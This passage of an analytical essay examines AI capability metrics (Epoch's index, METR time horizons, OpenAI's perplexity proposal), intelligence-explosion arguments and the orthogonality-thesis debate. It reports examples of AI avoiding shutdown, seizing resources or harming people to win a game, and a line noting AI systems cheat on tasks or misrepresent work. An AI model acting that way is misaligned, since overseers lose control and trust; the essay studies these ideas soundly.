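Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, but METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI estimates it from the models' scores.

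Time has a true zero, so it forms a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" is meaningful. A system with a four-hour horizon can do tasks twice as long as a system with a two-hour horizon, but it isn't necessarily twice as capable. METR measured horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, that one upgrade would have added more capability (426 minutes) than all earlier progress since the first computers (293 minutes).

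Epoch AI avoids this result by taking logarithms, so that every doubling counts equally. The upgrade is then worth 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight between one minute and 293 minutes. That seems more sensible, but not all doublings are equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

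The horizons also depend on the people METR timed. The pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated what would happen if those people were consistently faster or slower than others by a typical amount. Every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 hours to 28. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the times by the same number leaves their rate of growth alone. (If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.)

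Horizons are therefore better for tracking a trend than for describing what a particular system can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities it tests are also getting harder to measure, partly because timing a person on a month-long task takes a month.

### The perplexity dispute

Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons both measure finished AI systems. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of an earlier stage, called pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before:

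log-perplexity = the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2 and 3. Their average, 2 bits, is the model's log-perplexity, which AI researchers usually call pretraining loss. Its perplexity is 2², or 4, so it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that −log₂(p) is also the smallest number of bits needed to store a token with probability p, so a model that predicts text well can compress it into less space.

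In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Pachocki wants companies to compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

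According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Because most tokens in a text are easy to predict, a model can improve a great deal on the few that require real understanding without changing its log-perplexity much.

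Two days later METR analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on unseen code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how METR fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of roughly four to ten times.

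The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the recent steep fall to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, two years of research arrived in a single model in about March 2026, and the slow period before it makes the fall look steeper. It would be a mistake to conclude from the fall that AI is now getting intelligent seven times as fast.

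Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its measurements for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model can get a worse score per token without predicting the text any worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

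Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Techkoll reports that Kaplan argued this stage had greatly raised models' scores on measures such as Epoch AI's index while barely changing their loss.

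OpenAI's models support this. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The table combines this reading with scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Loss compared with GPT-4's | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about the same | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about the same | 142.7 |
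| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | lower | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about the same | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about the same | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | lower, similar to GPT-4.5's | 158.7 |

The reasoning model o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses were about the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it should have been more intelligent by Pachocki's measure, but it scored 9 points lower. GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a similar loss.

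Pachocki could reply that loss measures a model's underlying ability and that reinforcement learning only draws it out. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki acknowledges in the post that reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's perplexity. But a large part of what people mean by intelligence is how well a model can use its underlying ability. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict combined with the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Perplexity measures the first ability but leaves out most of the second.

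According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a change of pace to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December METR tentatively suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use a longer answer. A model that uses extra reasoning well can gain on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes, and a model with a much lower loss may gain less than expected if it doesn't use the extra reasoning as well.

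The size of the effect matters for OpenAI's proposal, since models would go on improving under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated by how much, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He fitted this equation:

Epoch index = a + (b × log-perplexity) + (c × release date)

The estimate for c was 6.9 points a year, meaning that a model tends to score 6.9 points higher than a model one year older with the same perplexity. Overall, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. The first figure is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A limit on perplexity would therefore cut the pace of progress by about half at most, if the leading companies' private models behave the same way. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and companies would presumably put more effort into the later stages of training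 if pretraining were off limits.

Ivanov's results were similar when he measured perplexity on code and on ordinary web pages, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve only reflects a growing focus on code. But he also shows that a company could easily cheat. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable.

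### Beyond the human range

Epoch AI's index lists only AI models, so it has no human baseline. Adding one would be difficult because a person's capability score could depend on the benchmark used. For example, two hypothetical benchmarks, one on counting objects in photographs and one on advanced mathematics, might each have a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1. GPT-5, with a capability of 150, would get half the questions right on both. A person who got 95% on the counting test and 5% on the mathematics test would have a capability of 179 on the first and 121 on the second, which is 29 points above GPT-5 or 29 points below.

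With both benchmarks in the index, the person's score would fall somewhere between the scores that each benchmark alone would suggest, and it would change whenever Epoch AI added another test. Models are easier to place on the scale than people because the same benchmarks tend to be hard for all models.

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, so they can't measure superintelligence on tasks that nobody can do. METR already has this problem on a small scale, because it has to estimate the times for tasks that none of its testers completed. Estimating how long a person would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be much harder.

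Perplexity allows a direct comparison between language models and people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted the next token in ordinary text better than people did. Machines thus reached a lower perplexity than ours before they could reliably do long division, which suggests that lower perplexity doesn't mean higher intelligence. Nor does anyone know in advance which abilities a model will have at a given perplexity. When Pachocki published the figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale.

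A claim about how far a machine is ahead of people needs a scale, even though we can see without one that it has done something no person could do. The best examples of such scales come from games. A chess player's rating depends on results against other rated players, and a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. The best programs are rated around 700 points above the highest rating any person has reached, which would mean a score of more than 50 to one. The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mainly by playing each other. Ratings work for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. The method doesn't carry over to scientific research, which has no opponent to beat, or to politics, which has opponents but no agreed way of keeping score.

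## Does an intelligence explosion need intelligence to be one quantity?

The term "intelligence explosion" suggests that intelligence is one quantity, which drives its own growth as AI systems design better AI systems. If there is no such quantity, the argument for an explosion can still work, but it needs a different premise.

### Good's argument in four steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in two sentences. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

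1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 mention only activities, so they don't need an overall quantity of intelligence. But "even better" in step 3 leaves open what the new machines are better at. They have to be better at designing machines for the process to continue, and at most other things too for it to count as an explosion of intelligence. Good infers general intelligence from skill at design without a premise that connects them.

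Treating intelligence as one quantity does little harm in Good's own case, because an ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity before it designs anything. It matters much more if the first machine is excellent at AI research but ordinary at other things, which is closer to what AI companies are trying to build. Each machine in the series could then be better than the last at designing machines without being any better at diplomacy.

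A smaller gap in Good's argument is that a machine could be a better designer than any of us and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, responds that people designed the first such machine. A better designer could improve on the best that people can do, and that includes the machine itself. But the "people" who designed it are a company with thousands of staff, and Good's machine only has to be better than any individual.

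Running many copies would probably solve this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes an AI about 500,000. That makes 20 million researchers, or 2 million if the estimate is ten times too high. (They assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.)

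### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, states the argument more carefully. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" means one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" means one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

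The step from AI to AI+ requires that we can improve the method that produced AI so that it produces more intelligent systems. Some methods can't be improved in this way. Parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproduction, and copying a human brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy cleverer than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and the same seems true of machine learning.

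The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that started the series. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never goes above about 21%.

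These percentages depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose four successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each ten times as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. He proposes using only measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. That helps when comparing mice with people, but few of us have any intuitions about how much more intelligent one AI++ is than another.

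Chalmers then shows how to do without intelligence altogether. The new argument uses two capacities, G and H, and makes three assumptions:

- G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it.
- We can create systems that have more G than we do.
- H is a capacity we care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

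It follows that G will explode and H will explode along with it, again unless something intervenes. For example, G could be programming ability and H could be the ability to do science. We only have to be able to compare systems on G and on H, without defining intelligence or agreeing that there is such a thing.

The hard part is linking a capacity that amplifies itself to the capacities people care about. People hope for or fear better science, new weapons or world peace from an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers points out that most of the capacities needed for these don't amplify themselves. They will explode only if they are correlated with one that does. Good programmers may also tend to be good at logic, but Chalmers warns that such correlations in people may not hold in machines.

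Chalmers makes the link easier to believe by weakening it. It needs to hold only within some type of system that we could build, not across all possible minds. G also doesn't have to bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems with H. For example, a brilliant programmer who is bad at diplomacy might still write a program that is good at it.

The link is now so weak, though, that an explosion in G might not change H much. Suppose that every tenfold increase in G adds one point to H. This satisfies Chalmers's condition, because H will reach any level if G gets high enough. But if physical limits stop G after a thousandfold increase, H will gain only three points. We need to know how quickly H rises with G, as well as whether it rises at all.

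### The exchange with the commentators

A philosophy journal published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper, and he replied to many of them in 2012. Several commentators thought that AI would lack something essential to intelligence, such as understanding. Chalmers answers that the argument still works if we define intelligence as understanding, because systems with more understanding could create systems with more still. Perhaps they could, but each new definition needs its own proportionality thesis, and it isn't obvious that someone who understands twice as much can build something that understands twice as much again.

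The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence we invent will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would still be important.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers replies that the argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, so a series like McDermott's doesn't count. This reply is logically correct, but it makes the argument depend on whether a series with improvements of at least a fixed size is possible. Chalmers agrees that this is the central issue and regrets that no commentator looked closely at it.

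The most instructive objection came from a teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody believes this, because pupils' brains have limits and someone who teaches 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better. A defender of Good can say that AI is different because designers can replace the whole system, including its equivalent of a brain. That is a good reply, but it relies on facts about AI research, not on the form of Good's argument.

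### The growth model

Economists have a standard way of asking whether research can speed itself up. One version of their model is:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^c

Here A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A is growing. R is the amount of research labour, b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c measures how much adding labour speeds up progress.

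Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling its efficiency is then like doubling the number of researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R gives, for some constant k:

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − b + c)

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(b − c) times as long as the one before. If b is 1 and c is 1.2, that is 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 10.4 and the one after that 9.1. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, though physical limits would stop the process before then. If c is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The first three then take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months, and AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The ratio c ÷ b is called the returns to research, and progress speeds up only if it is above 1.

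Intelligence doesn't appear in this model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) says the model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. Copies of the same AI researcher could become cheaper and more numerous without any of them becoming more intelligent. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

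Researchers estimate the returns by comparing how fast software in a particular field improved with how fast the research effort grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of these estimates and adds a new one.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
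| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the more optimistic figures were right. They average results from three fields to get b = 1.01 and c = 1.40. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

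Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are shaky. One study measured research labour crudely, by counting the authors who had published in a field. Computing power also grew very quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. With a fixed stock of computers, the returns could be lower.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, which the simple model leaves out. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can easily, the condition for an explosion is still that c is greater than b. If it can't, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for the same machines, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set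 off an explosion without AI, and this hasn't happened.

### Can quantity replace quality?

In the growth model, better researchers are equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore replaces the single quantity A with two, efficiency, as before, and the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs both to grow fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency grows, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only the share of tasks grows, the same computers are spread over more work, and the total supply of research labour doesn't increase.

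In Tadepalli's central estimate, the returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. An explosion happened in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which is more informative. Whether AI is intelligent enough to do research may therefore matter less than how efficiently it can do it.

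But Tadepalli's model still relies partly on a single scale. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share that AI can do from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a person, and assumes that AI can do everything up to a certain length and nothing longer. On this assumption, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. But if AI's abilities are uneven, it may still fail at some short tasks when much longer ones have become easy.

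### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach our level, but objects to the growth that defenders of the hypothesis predict. They expect machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are, and Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 paper fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth has since slowed and the population is now about eight billion.

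Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

This is true, but the growth model already includes it, since that is what b measures. And chips did keep doubling, because companies put in enough extra effort to make up for the harder problems. In an explosion, AI would supply the extra effort. Whether it would supply enough depends on whether c is greater than b, and the existence of diminishing returns doesn't settle that. Thorstad's stronger objection is to ask why the answer should stay the same as AI improves a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues admit that economists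 have tested these models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

Thorstad also gives bottlenecks as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If you speed up nine-tenths of a process and can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. But that limit would rise to 25 times if one more doubling of AI's time horizon cut the remaining part from 10% to 4%. A bottleneck stops an explosion only if it stays hard to automate for long enough, and nobody knows which parts of AI research will.

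Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in ratings. But every 400-point increase in rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the odds rise exponentially when ratings rise linearly. Without an agreed unit, neither side can say whether intelligence is growing exponentially. The growth model avoids this problem because computing cost has a unit.

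The most damaging objection to Chalmers concerns his example of Alan Turing. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by saying that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also treats skill at design as intelligence, as Good does in step 3. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. If Chalmers talked only about design ability, the example would still fail, because Turing's computers had no obvious ability to design anything. The objection doesn't affect the growth model, whose estimates come from decades of data on software.

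Thorstad argues against the strongest version of the hypothesis. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the researcher Tom Davidson defend a weaker version, which they consider nearly as worrying and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities in dangerous ways within a short time. That seems right, since a tenfold speed-up that lasted two years and then faded would be far from infinite but would still produce twenty years of progress in that time.

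Ord's mathematics also counts against the extreme version, in which growth heads towards infinity at a definite date. This requires the time each round of improvement takes to shrink towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If that never changed, there would be no such date, however large each improvement was, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

The weaker version still needs copies of an AI to be worth about as much as extra researchers. In an online discussion of their paper, Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating a talented engineer. The copies might be better value than new recruits, because a company that keeps hiring eventually runs out of people as good as the original engineer. A commenter agreed about the first few copies, but expected a company staffed entirely by them to be a "literal groupthink factory", because they would all have the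 same blind spots. Both are probably right, and whether c is greater than b could depend on how many copies can be added before the gains start to shrink.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI now does enough research for us to check some of this. According to Anthropic's measurements, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

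That is a remarkable rise in five months, but if AI did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic got such figures by sorting its work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of task remain as possible bottlenecks.

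Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in safety research. In some situations, AI systems also predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. One system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

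How long a task takes people doesn't by itself determine whether AI can do it, although Tadepalli's model assumes that it does. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, but AI completes other research tasks that take people just as long. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

Even within research, then, one ability doesn't always bring another, as Chalmers warned. Chan and colleagues add that success on benchmarks may not make real work more productive. A company's AI might keep getting better scores without speeding up the company's research much.

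AI agents can quickly test a change to a model and measure the result, which suits research on making AI more capable. Safety is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues note that nobody can yet rely on AI systems for oversight, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Capability research could therefore speed up more than safety research.

### If only research skill grew

If AI kept getting better at AI research and at nothing else, the work it can already do would still become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold every year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. With an explosion in efficiency, this could happen much sooner. Anyone could then afford to do what only the richest companies can do now, including harmful things.

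This would not be superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because the systems would negotiate, teach and run organisations about as well as they do today, only in far greater numbers. Having more of them would help with some of this work, such as tutoring more pupils, but many mediocre negotiators together can't match a great one.

The other abilities would probably improve too, though. Chalmers points out that a designer can create abilities it doesn't have, so a company with millions of automated researchers could have them build a better negotiator. Language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, but this is a weaker reason. Much of that pattern may come from companies training each model on many kinds of tasks, and it could stop if AI systems began choosing the training and aimed only to improve research ability.

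Their success would depend partly on how easily they could tell good negotiating from bad. A program can check a proof or run code in seconds, so models can practise on millions of examples. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. In diplomacy it may take years to find out whether a treaty was a good idea, and nobody can go back and try a different one. More research labour would help to build simulations and find better substitutes for real experience, but the results of real treaties would take just as long to appear.

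An explosion in research skill would probably spread unevenly across abilities. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which might give society more time to respond. But hacking is one of the abilities people fear most in AI, and it is easy to practise because a break-in either works or fails.

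## Do superintelligence arguments switch between senses of intelligence?

An AI that could break into any computer would be dangerous if someone misused it, or if it pursued goals that conflicted with ours. One step in the standard argument is that a machine could have such goals no matter how intelligent it became. Some philosophers reply that this is believable only if "intelligent" means something different here than in the earlier step, where AI surpasses us.

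An argument that depends on a word changing meaning commits the fallacy of equivocation. An example is "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark." If "light" means "not heavy" throughout, the second premise is false, and if it means "pale" throughout, the first is false.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else, as money is for most people. Bostrom's examples of final goals a superintelligence could have include making paperclips and counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

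"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming less intelligent might not stay highly intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is instrumental intelligence. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them, a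 machine might plan superbly without the ability to do so.

The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. The argument uses it to show that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

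1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

They accept both premises, but think that each is true in a different sense of "intelligence".

The claim about control depends on what a system takes into account. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it considers only moves on the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous. It realises that it would play better with more computing power, that it needs electricity, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. To realise these things, it has to look beyond the chessboard. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, where the frame is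 whatever a system treats as relevant to its problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

People can also reconsider their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon think that general intelligence includes this ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They say the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given.

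Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary successor to AlphaGo. Proponents of the standard argument expect it to work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can recognize so many relevant considerations would miss that one, and they call drawing the line there "arbitrary".

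So they think the argument faces a dilemma. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would consider only moves on the board, and one with general intelligence might give up a pointless goal. They add that saying general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't help, because the thesis would then cover only part of what the machine can do.

Their objection differs from the feather example because we can't infer an object's colour from its weight, whereas a machine with general intelligence also has instrumental intelligence. A defender can therefore repair the argument by adding the premise that even a generally intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. The argument is then valid, but we still need to find out whether the new premise is true.

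### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that there are two kinds of intelligence, since he can't think of any mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal. He argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because people can, but would rarely have a reason to change it.

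Suppose a machine whose only goal is to maximise paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim, not maximising them.

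There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the machine and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts ecosystem protection as its goal. If the machine agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips. The machine agrees because this will result in more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases like this to separate two versions of the thesis. The cases refute the strong version, which holds that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. They do not refute the weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment.

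Häggström also answers the complaint about an arbitrary line, arguing that a superintelligence could consider any thought we can without accepting it. For example, a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, a machine that cares only about Go would reject the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, because it would take "negative utility" to mean winning fewer games.

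This reply works for statements about utility, but not for every statement on Müller and Cannon's list. World domination, for example, would make people suffer whatever anyone's goals are. The better reply is that a superintelligence would know this but could still not care about it.

Critics said much the same to Müller and Cannon in an online discussion of their paper. One asked readers to imagine being trapped in a simulation where everyone else is an unconscious character, and all the real people will be tortured forever if white loses a certain game of Go. Most of us would bribe, cheat and seize power to make white win. We would understand every moral objection but not be moved by it, because we wouldn't care about anything we harmed. A machine that cared only about Go would always be in that position.

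The authors replied that they interpret the orthogonality thesis as saying that an agent can't even consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. But Bostrom's wording restricts only the link between intelligence and goals, and leaves a machine free to think about anything. The authors had also written that superintelligent AI would definitely escape control, but they conceded that the argument may need only the claim that it could.

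### Thinking about a goal without changing it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung gives the same basic answer as Häggström, that understanding morality doesn't entail being motivated by it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. Dung uses a football example to explain why it would keep its goal. If I want my team to win, I have a reason not to start supporting the other side, because I might then join them and help beat my old team.

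This shows that a machine with one fixed goal could reason about ethics without being moved by it, but not that a real superintelligence would have one fixed goal. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that Bostrom answers objections by appealing to the possibility of stable, overwhelming final goals. Häggström admits that his own reply to Lindenfors is slightly circular because it assumes that such goals are possible.

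People do seem to revise their goals. Some apparent cases are only changes of method, as when someone who wants to be healthy gives up chocolate. But Bostrom gives a real case, in which someone who doesn't much like children decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Dung suggests that our true final goals might be basic drives that we don't revise, such as those for food and oxygen. Hunger strikers are a problem for this suggestion, because they override the drive for food in favour of something they value more. We have many competing goals, and reflection can change which of them takes priority.

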